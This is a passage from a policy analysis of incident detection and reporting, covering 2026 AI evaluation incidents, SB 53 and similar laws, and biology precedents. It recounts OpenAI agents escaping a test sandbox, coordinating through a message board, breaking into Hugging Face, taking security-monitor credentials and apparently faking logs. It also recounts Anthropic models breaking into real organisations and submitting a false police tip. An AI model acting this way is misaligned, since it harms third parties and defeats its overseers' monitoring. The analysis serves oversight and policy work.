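| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping runs | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 70 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | 106 |

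The count could start slightly earlier, on 8 May. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, the first related activity was that day, when an agent with an impossible task wrote a file to the same service.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came nine days after the intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. The company then moved quickly, taking a day to connect the alert to the intrusion and another to tell Hugging Face and the public. It published the full report 36 days later. Almost all of the damaging delay therefore came before 19 July. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than once by then, so the delay was not simply a failure of detection.

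The internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, 40 to 45 days before the intrusion. Its observation did not lead to a wider response, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the message board existed. In the response chain, this was mainly a failure of reporting, because the information did not reach the people in the company who needed it.

The June alert failed at a later stage. Sabin reports that responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The warning had reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they decided that stopping it was unnecessary. They made that decision 13 days before the intrusion and 22 days before OpenAI began to stop the runs.

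The outage on 4 July was obvious, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, but they did not yet understand what the agents had been doing with it. According to CyberScoop, evaluations resumed on 7 July, so the agents took about a day to set up a new board and get back online. The intrusion began two days after that.

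OpenAI had monitors that might have connected these signs. It was already checking the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these hacking tests, where the models had fewer safeguards than the public versions. These priorities were backwards, because close observation is most useful in tests of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That much warning would have been valuable, but the team in late May had given the company about six weeks. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, and a new incident may look different.

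Hindsight also makes the early signs look clearer than they were at the time. Models often take odd shortcuts in training, and an agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file does not look like the start of a break-in. OpenAI seems undecided about how much to concede. It acknowledged in its technical report, as Sabin quotes it, that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in its own summary the same day. The second wording is fairer for the June alert, because staff knew by then that agents were moving through the network.

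OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule been in place in June, and had the system rated the alert as severe enough, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to continue the run rather than a reason to stop it. The rule would not have helped in late May, when colleagues gave the warning and no alarm went off.

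### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

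The earliest of these cases dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months before anyone looked for it. Finding it then took a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped uncover the problem sooner.

The quick search also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January, that had gone undetected for at least six months. The outside review helped before the reviewers had examined anything, because Anthropic had to gather the records properly to hand them over.

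Anthropic's next disclosure concerned a much smaller harm and a similar delay. On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still active, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for collecting information on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

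Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days. It told the police on 7 October and the public on 9 October. The police complained of a "two-month delay", but they had waited 81 days, which is closer to three months. Detection took 72 of those days, so if Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip, their wait would have been only nine days shorter.

The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers cases where Claude got around access restrictions on other websites, describes the real-world impact as minimal. The company reasonably regards these actions as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. But its monitoring played no part in limiting the damage. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false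 tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the submission in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. Both organisations had held the evidence since July, and the police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip.

The two companies' delays had different causes. Anthropic was slow mainly because nobody had read the transcripts, and reading more of them would have prevented much of the delay. At OpenAI, people had read some of the evidence but either did not pass it on or did not act on it. If OpenAI had only increased monitoring, they would probably have mishandled the additional warnings too.

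### The costs of looking

After it found the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, which Claude then examined more closely. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that finds known incidents may still miss incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

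Only another AI model can read transcripts at this scale. Running such a monitor, like OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, takes computing power that the developer would rather use for research. The monitor may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking, especially if the same company trained both. Having people check a random sample of the transcripts the monitor cleared would help, because reviewers who see only the flagged ones never learn what it missed.

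The monitoring system also needs protection from the models, because an agent that can interfere with monitoring is a much worse problem than one that only triggers an alert. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets inside the company. Sabin reports that these included credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool.

In biology, fewer people share the work of monitoring, and software can do less of it. Committee members usually have other jobs, and researchers who must report every small change to a protocol will spend less time on research or stop reporting some changes. More frequent checks therefore make sense for the minority of projects that could become dangerous within a few steps. For most others, a yearly review is probably enough.

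Confidentiality limits who can monitor research. Companies that order DNA may not want competitors to learn what they are developing, and Wittmann and colleagues restricted access to their most sensitive data because it could have helped someone evade screening. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations in its October disclosure, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons justify withholding details from the public, but they are weaker when an evaluator has agreed to keep the details secret.

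Developers also decide how far back an evaluator may look. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the intrusion but not the sighting in late May, the alert in June or the outage. An evaluator with access to the whole period could have checked OpenAI's account of why its staff let the work continue.

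## Getting incidents reported and sorted quickly

In late May 2026, the warning inside OpenAI did not reach anyone who could act on it. A reporting duty sets out in advance who must report what, to whom, and how soon. Here, an incident is an event that caused harm or breached a safeguard, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Biology rules require reports of some incidents and some near misses. The new American laws on frontier AI cover only a narrow range of very serious incidents, and California's did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

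### The parts of a reporting duty

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
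- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

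The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and a note of whether it involved internal use of the model, and the developer can amend it later. A report this short doesn't take 15 days to write. The time is presumably for working out whether the incident qualifies, so a clearer definition would allow a shorter deadline.

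Members of the public can report incidents too, through the same confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. Legislators and the governor may see them, though CalMatters (2025) notes that their copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized summary each year.

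Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act if they ignore it. For any company the penalty covers, the maximum per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The attorney general also has to learn of a violation before seeking a penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions.

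New York and Illinois have copied the four kinds of incident almost word for word, but with a 72-hour deadline. Both laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York and Illinois also start counting earlier than California. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough information for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same test. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's duty as applying only once an incident has definitely occurred. Under that interpretation, if a developer had good grounds for suspicion on 1 March and confirmed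 the incident on 31 March, its report would be due on 4 March in New York and 15 April in California. The later starting point accounts for 30 of the 42 days between those deadlines.

The European Union has two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for those systems. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers report to the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73. The Act requires these developers to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these deadlines apply even when a developer reasonably suspects, but has not confirmed, that its model was involved. However, Latham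 & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear.

Biology has older reporting rules. A company testing a drug on people must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any reaction that is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. Laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must report accidents with engineered genetic material. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, the strictest. NIH (2026) currently requires immediate notice of some exposures at level 2 and of even potential exposures at levels 3 and 4.

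| Rule | Deadline | Counted from | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 as enacted | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Determination or reasonable belief; discovery if imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California |
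| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Reasonable belief; discovery if imminent | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; for imminent danger, as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness | National market surveillance authority |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office |
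| FDA, drug trials | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | Deciding that the case qualifies; for the 7 days, first receiving the information | FDA and all researchers testing the drug |
| NIH, current guidelines | 30 days; immediately for some exposures | The event | NIH |
| NIH, draft of August 2026 | None in NIH's summary of the changes | – | NIH for serious cases; the institution for minor ones |

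The NIH draft, which was open for comment until 19 October 2026, would change what institutions report and who sees it. It covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered material. Institutions would have to tell NIH about any incident at levels 3 and 4, any suspected infection of a laboratory worker, and any breach of the rules. A mouse bite at level 2 that needed only first aid would be reported to the institution but not to NIH. The institution would have to post every report, including minor ones, on a public website.

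This is nearly the opposite of the AI laws, which require few incidents to be reported to the state and keep those reports secret. Publication would let other laboratories learn from small accidents and let outsiders spot an institution that never reports any. It could also make researchers hesitate to report a bite.

### Why the OpenAI incident did not count

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

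The clause on deception is a closer call because it does not require injury. Mission Local says METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving a developer to get around monitoring. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out this deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill.

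The state could still conclude that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since that wording is open to interpretation. But METR published its findings in late August, about two weeks after Snow spoke. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That fairly describes the law's purpose but does not address the faked logs.

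The best argument for widening the definition is that governments cannot learn from incidents they never hear about. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins by choice, and KQED notes that other developers may have had break-ins they did not disclose. Meta later disclosed one, and Reuters tied OpenAI to another case from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the definition is so narrow, Cal OES could receive no reports whether every developer was complying or none were.

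The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked for a tougher law. The request deserves some credit because OpenAI opposed an earlier and stronger California bill, SB 1047. It also serves OpenAI's interests, because a wider reporting duty would make its competitors disclose the kind of incident it has already had to admit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but this can't be tested because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

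There are reasonable arguments against a wider reporting duty. Reports of every odd thing an agent does would overwhelm a small office, and a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. The duty could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, because California's deadline runs from discovery and a developer that doesn't read its transcripts has nothing to report.

Whether the wider definition would bring in too many reports depends on how it is written. When Anthropic widened its search of old transcripts, the first scan flagged millions for signs of internet access, but the whole search found only four serious incidents. It would be absurd to require a report for every sign of internet access, but a duty to report each confirmed case of a model breaking into someone else's system would have produced four reports from that search.

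A wider definition could have helped in OpenAI's case, depending on when the company reported, if it had covered any model that reached the internet from a test meant to keep it offline. Counting from the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, ten days before the break-in began, and a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the break-in. Counting from the sighting in late May, either deadline would have expired more than three weeks before the break-in. So the shorter deadline would have mattered only because OpenAI missed its first chance to report. Under either deadline, the report would have helped only if someone at Cal OES had read it and phoned the company.

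California should probably also require reports of confirmed escapes from test environments and confirmed break-ins, even if no one is harmed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent.

### The gene therapy reports that NIH never received

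Even a broad duty to report incidents can fail if people ignore it. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder called OTC deficiency, which he controlled with diet and drugs. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified adenovirus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He died four days later. FDA investigators found that earlier participants had suffered severe liver reactions. Under the trial's own rules, the researchers should have stopped and told the agency after those reactions, but they carried on.

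After the death, NIH asked the researchers running other adenovirus trials for their records of serious adverse events. They sent records of 691 events. NIH's rules had required them to report such events immediately, and they had done so for 39, or 5.6%.

The 652 serious adverse events include any death, hospital stay or comparable harm during a trial, whatever the cause. Many of the participants were already very ill, so the figure doesn't show how many injuries gene therapy caused. Not all of the events were hidden from regulators either, since some researchers had told the FDA about deaths but not NIH, arguing that the disease was to blame and not the therapy. Companies had a reason to prefer the FDA because it kept such reports confidential, while NIH discussed them in public.

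The figure does show that nearly everyone was failing to meet a duty to NIH, and that NIH had not noticed. It may even understate the failure, because the 691 events include only those researchers produced when asked. The penalties were slow and small. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a hospital in the trial together paid just over $1 million to settle federal allegations, without admitting wrongdoing.

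Two weaknesses of the gene therapy rules could easily recur in AI. First, the researchers who had to report harm also judged whether their own therapy had caused it, and they had a strong incentive to blame the disease. A developer deciding whether its model's deception "materially" increased a risk has a similar conflict of interest. Second, NIH waited for reports to arrive. It learned how many were missing only when it asked for the records, which it could have done at any time before Gelsinger died.

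### Punishment and protection

Penalties can make people hide incidents, so a heavier penalty for silence may not get more of them reported. Aviation took a different approach after a crash near Washington on 1 December 1974. The crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

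In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

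In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers and pilots who reported their own mistakes. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The airspace had not become that much more dangerous, so controllers were reporting incidents that would previously have gone unreported. The change is too large to dismiss, though a before-and-after comparison in one small country cannot separate the effect of the legal protection from the effect of the publicity around it.

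The AI laws penalise companies that fail to report incidents but give no immunity to companies that do. Illinois will send each report directly to its attorney general, the only official who can sue over violations, whereas aviation deliberately sends reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI after the company disclosed the break-in. The investigation was clearly justified, but it may make other developers less willing to disclose incidents. The EU code is slightly gentler. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", although this does not rule out a penalty.

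Aviation's solution would need some changes to work for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual break-in would often identify the developer. Blanket immunity would also be too generous to a large company that had been careless. A better policy would protect individual engineers who report mistakes and companies that promptly report near misses, but keep penalties for real harm and concealment.

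This suggests two layers of reporting. The first is mandatory, with penalties, and covers a short list of serious incidents. The second is a confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot fine anyone. The second would receive more reports, including most of the early warnings. For example, an AI agent that finds a way onto the internet and does nothing there has harmed nobody, but other developers would want to know how it got out.

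Near misses also need records. The EU code asks developers to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, because it may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone realises it matters. OpenAI had this problem in July, when staff rebuilding an overloaded service wiped the agents' message board before they understood what it was.

### Protecting the people who speak up

Employees may report incidents that their company does not. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it a monthly update. Every quarter, they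 must show each report to officers and directors, except anyone accused in it.

The act also helps employees in court. A dismissed employee has to show only that speaking up probably contributed to the dismissal. The company can nearly always find another reason, but it must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The weak point is coverage, which is limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include most of a safety team, but perhaps not an engineer who maintains an internal service and finds strange messages on it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. At OpenAI in May, the agents had not injured anyone, and it is far from clear that anyone had broken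 a law. A worried engineer would have had to decide whether a message board amounted to a catastrophic risk before knowing whether the law offered any protection.

Illinois has copied the ban on retaliation and the anonymous internal channel, but not the rule that shifts the burden of proof to the company. New York's final act omits these protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter found the existing protections too limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel where insiders can communicate anonymously. A simple improvement in all these places would be to protect anyone who reports in good faith what they believe to be an incident or near miss, even if they turn out to be wrong.

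Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for ordinary reporting, because by the time somebody is willing to risk a career over a problem, colleagues have usually had several chances to deal with it.

### After a report arrives

California, New York and Illinois require an office to review developers' reports, but their reporting provisions set no deadline for the review. A developer in New York will have three days to report an incident, but the state could take months to read the report. New York and Illinois also require each large developer to name three contacts who can take calls from officials, but they don't require the state to name an officer responsible for making those calls.

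The first task is triage, which means sorting reports by severity and urgency. Singer and colleagues list it among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A sensible first sort would check whether the incident is still going on, how bad it could become, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether other organisations have the same weakness. A contained accident that injured one person may be less urgent than an escape that harmed no one but happened through software every developer uses.

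Triage saves a lot of work. Suppose an office receives 300 reports a month and has three reviewers, who each work 160 hours a month. If every report gets a full four-hour assessment, they can complete 120 a month. The backlog grows by 180 a month, so after half a year 1,080 reports are waiting, which is nine months of work. An urgent report that joins the back of this queue will be reviewed too late to be useful.

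Now suppose somebody first spends ten minutes on each report and sends the most worrying fifth for full assessment:

- first sort: 300 × 10 minutes = 50 hours
- full assessment of 60 reports: 60 × 4 hours = 240 hours
- full assessment of 30 others, chosen at random: 30 × 4 hours = 120 hours

The total is 410 of the 480 available hours, and nothing urgent has to wait long. The random sample is worth the hours because it is the only way to find out what the first sort is missing. If the reviewers find a serious case among the 30 sampled reports, there are probably several more among the 210 nobody has assessed.

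Each serious report then needs one named person who stays responsible for it until it is closed. The problem of "many hands" affects regulators as well as laboratories. In Illinois, two bodies will receive each report, and each could easily assume that the other has called the developer. The named person also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a supervisor who is alerted automatically if nothing has happened by a set time. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the EU code requires developers to keep updating their reports, which helps because there is always a next date for following up.

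The office also has to warn others who may be at risk. A company testing a drug must send its urgent safety reports to every researcher testing it, as well as to the FDA. The state AI laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government, but do not require anyone to warn other developers or any organisations a model has attacked.

OpenAI's public disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins it had missed. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search.

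California's legislators defended secrecy by arguing that an incident report could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but a warning can omit most of them. Without naming OpenAI, officials could have told every frontier developer to check its logs because agents in hacking tests had reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software. If the warning itself would help attackers, officials can send it privately to those who can fix the problem and publish it later. The Microsoft-led team that found gaps in DNA screening warned those who could fix them before going public.

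People are unlikely to report and sort incidents quickly the first time unless they have practised. US rules require laboratories that hold the most dangerous listed pathogens to hold a drill or exercise at least once a year. In AI, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises with companies in 2024, in which participants talked through their response to an imaginary security incident. These discussions help participants find out who thinks they are in charge, but rarely uncover practical problems such as an out-of-date phone number.

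A better rehearsal would start with an unannounced test report on a Friday evening. The organisers would record when someone opened it, when the named person learned of it, when that person reached the developer, and when the developer could have stopped the work. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would make a good scenario, as long as the participants do not know the outcome. The on-call staff would have to decide, without anyone senior present, whether to stop a valuable test on incomplete evidence. If most of them let it continue, the company would learn something about how its rules work in practice without a real break-in.

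### Silence, floods and neglected reports

If a reporting system receives no reports, the work may be very safe, or people may not be reporting incidents. An overseer can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing the reports with an independent source. Suppose developers report 15 incidents in a year, and auditors who examine a sample of records find 20, of which only 6 had been reported. This would suggest that developers report about 30% of incidents and that the true total is around 50. The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear in both lists. Illinois will be able to try something like this after 2028, when large developers must have yearly independent audits. California's law doesn't require audits, so its officials would have to use press reports and whistleblowers for comparison.

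A reporting system can also fail by collecting too many reports. Companies testing drugs risk trouble if they fail to report a reaction they should have, but very little if they report one unnecessarily. In 2010 the FDA tightened its definition of what to report to discourage uninformative reports, but this doesn't seem to have worked very well. FDA staff later checked 160 urgent safety reports from cancer drug trials and found that only 22, or 14%, were informative (Jarow et al., 2016). The agency's cancer office had been receiving more than 17,000 such reports a year.

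When there are too many reports, making minor ones easier to handle is usually better than raising the reporting threshold, which can exclude the near misses that give the earliest warning. A standard form helps, and the NIH draft would require one. Developers could also group similar minor events into a monthly summary and file individual reports only for anything new or ongoing.

Outsiders can't easily tell when an office neglects reports, because the figures still show reports arriving on time and being filed. The people who report are the first to notice that nothing changes, and after a while they stop reporting. SB 53's monthly updates to internal whistleblowers are a sensible defence, and state offices could also send monthly updates to members of the public who report incidents. The yearly summaries due from California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029 could include the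 median time from report to first action and the share of reports that led to any action. None of the three laws requires either figure, so an office could comply without revealing that it had done nothing about the reports it received.

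## Pauses agreed by researchers themselves

Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop a dangerous line of work before any regulator had heard of it. This can be the quickest kind of oversight, because the people who notice the danger can stop the work without waiting for a regulator's decision. But a researcher who ignores such an agreement usually breaks no law, so something other than the law has to hold people to it.

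A pause is more likely to hold if few laboratories can do the work, their scientists agree about the danger, and funders or journals can penalize a breach. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of keeping to a pause. The chance that all *n* laboratories keep to it is 0.99^*n*, which is 95% for 5 laboratories, 67% for 40 and 5% for 300. In practice, scientists watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But one breach is enough to defeat the pause if the first successful experiment is itself the danger.

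In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the physicist Leo Szilard could not get even the small field of nuclear fission to agree to stop publishing. He asked colleagues to do so in spring 1939 because fission could lead to a bomb, but some refused. He then asked journals to register papers but hold them back, which also proved difficult. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers were disappearing from an American journal, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

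### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, calling the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and others worried that the technique could make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics or put cancer genes into harmless ones. A small group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One member, David Baltimore, recalled of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". In a letter in *Science* on 26 July, the group asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new resistance or toxin genes and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

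The letter was not binding, but the US National Academy of Sciences had asked the group to advise NIH, which paid for much of the research. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and no breach became known during the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated risk. The meeting's statement extended the pause for the most dangerous experiments but allowed most others to go ahead with suitable containment, so Aidinoff and Kaiser's description of the result as a temporary extension of the pause is only partly right. NIH issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded on 23 June 1976, 698 days after the letter. The scientists had taken only about three months to go from their first meeting to calling for a worldwide pause.

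The historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, though people often remember it as a model of calm self-government. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos, participants did not start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. Fear of legal liability therefore seems to have contributed to the researchers' self-regulation.

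Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who both study how science and democracy interact, argue that the Asilomar organisers defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers focused on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The public had no chance to say whether these were the right questions. Hurlbut also objects to the lesson many scientists took from Asilomar, that scientists see the future first and the law can only catch up. If Hurlbut is right, the pacing problem is partly an excuse for leaving the early decisions to scientists.

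The public did get a say later, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on the research. A review board that included ordinary residents then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went further than NIH's guidelines, adding a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. Biotechnology companies flourished there afterwards, so public scrutiny evidently did not drive the industry away.

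Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the scientists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they add that voluntary pauses have "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient".

The defence of Asilomar, that nobody else could have acted so soon, supports the scientists' decision to stop much better than the way they set the terms for starting again. In 1974 hardly anyone outside the field understood the technique well enough to see the danger. The Cambridge hearing took place 23 months after the letter, and Congress considered several bills later in the decade but passed none. But by the time of the Asilomar meeting, the scientists had had seven months to invite other people.

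### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December a US advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details when publishing the work. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could help the virus spread between mammals, but the pause lasted 369 days.

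The pause bound only the researchers who signed it, but they included the leaders of most of the laboratories doing this work. It began after the two most worrying experiments had been done, and it did not cover their publication. The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers had appeared by the end of June, before the pause was half over.

The pause overran because nobody had decided what had to be done within the 60 days or who had to do it. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February backed a longer pause, and governments then needed time to decide on safety conditions. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over, arguing that they had explained the benefits of the work and that some governments had finished their reviews. They told colleagues in countries that were still deciding, including the US, to wait. The following month, the US health department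 published a process for reviewing grants for this research, and in 2014 the US government ordered a funding pause.

The researchers who called the pause and decided when to end it were also those with the most to gain from restarting. They explained themselves to the public, but no forum could have extended the pause against their wishes. Still, they waited six times as long as they had promised, which suggests they took the objections seriously. They could have avoided much of the uncertainty by stating at the start which decision would end the pause and who would make it.

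### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

If a scientist edits the genes of an embryo and it becomes a person, that person's descendants can inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing for reproduction until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Most scientists in the field shared this view. But there was no list of laboratories that had promised to wait, and the organisers had no power to make anyone do so.

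On 25 November 2018, journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, had gone ahead with editing human embryos for pregnancy. A woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

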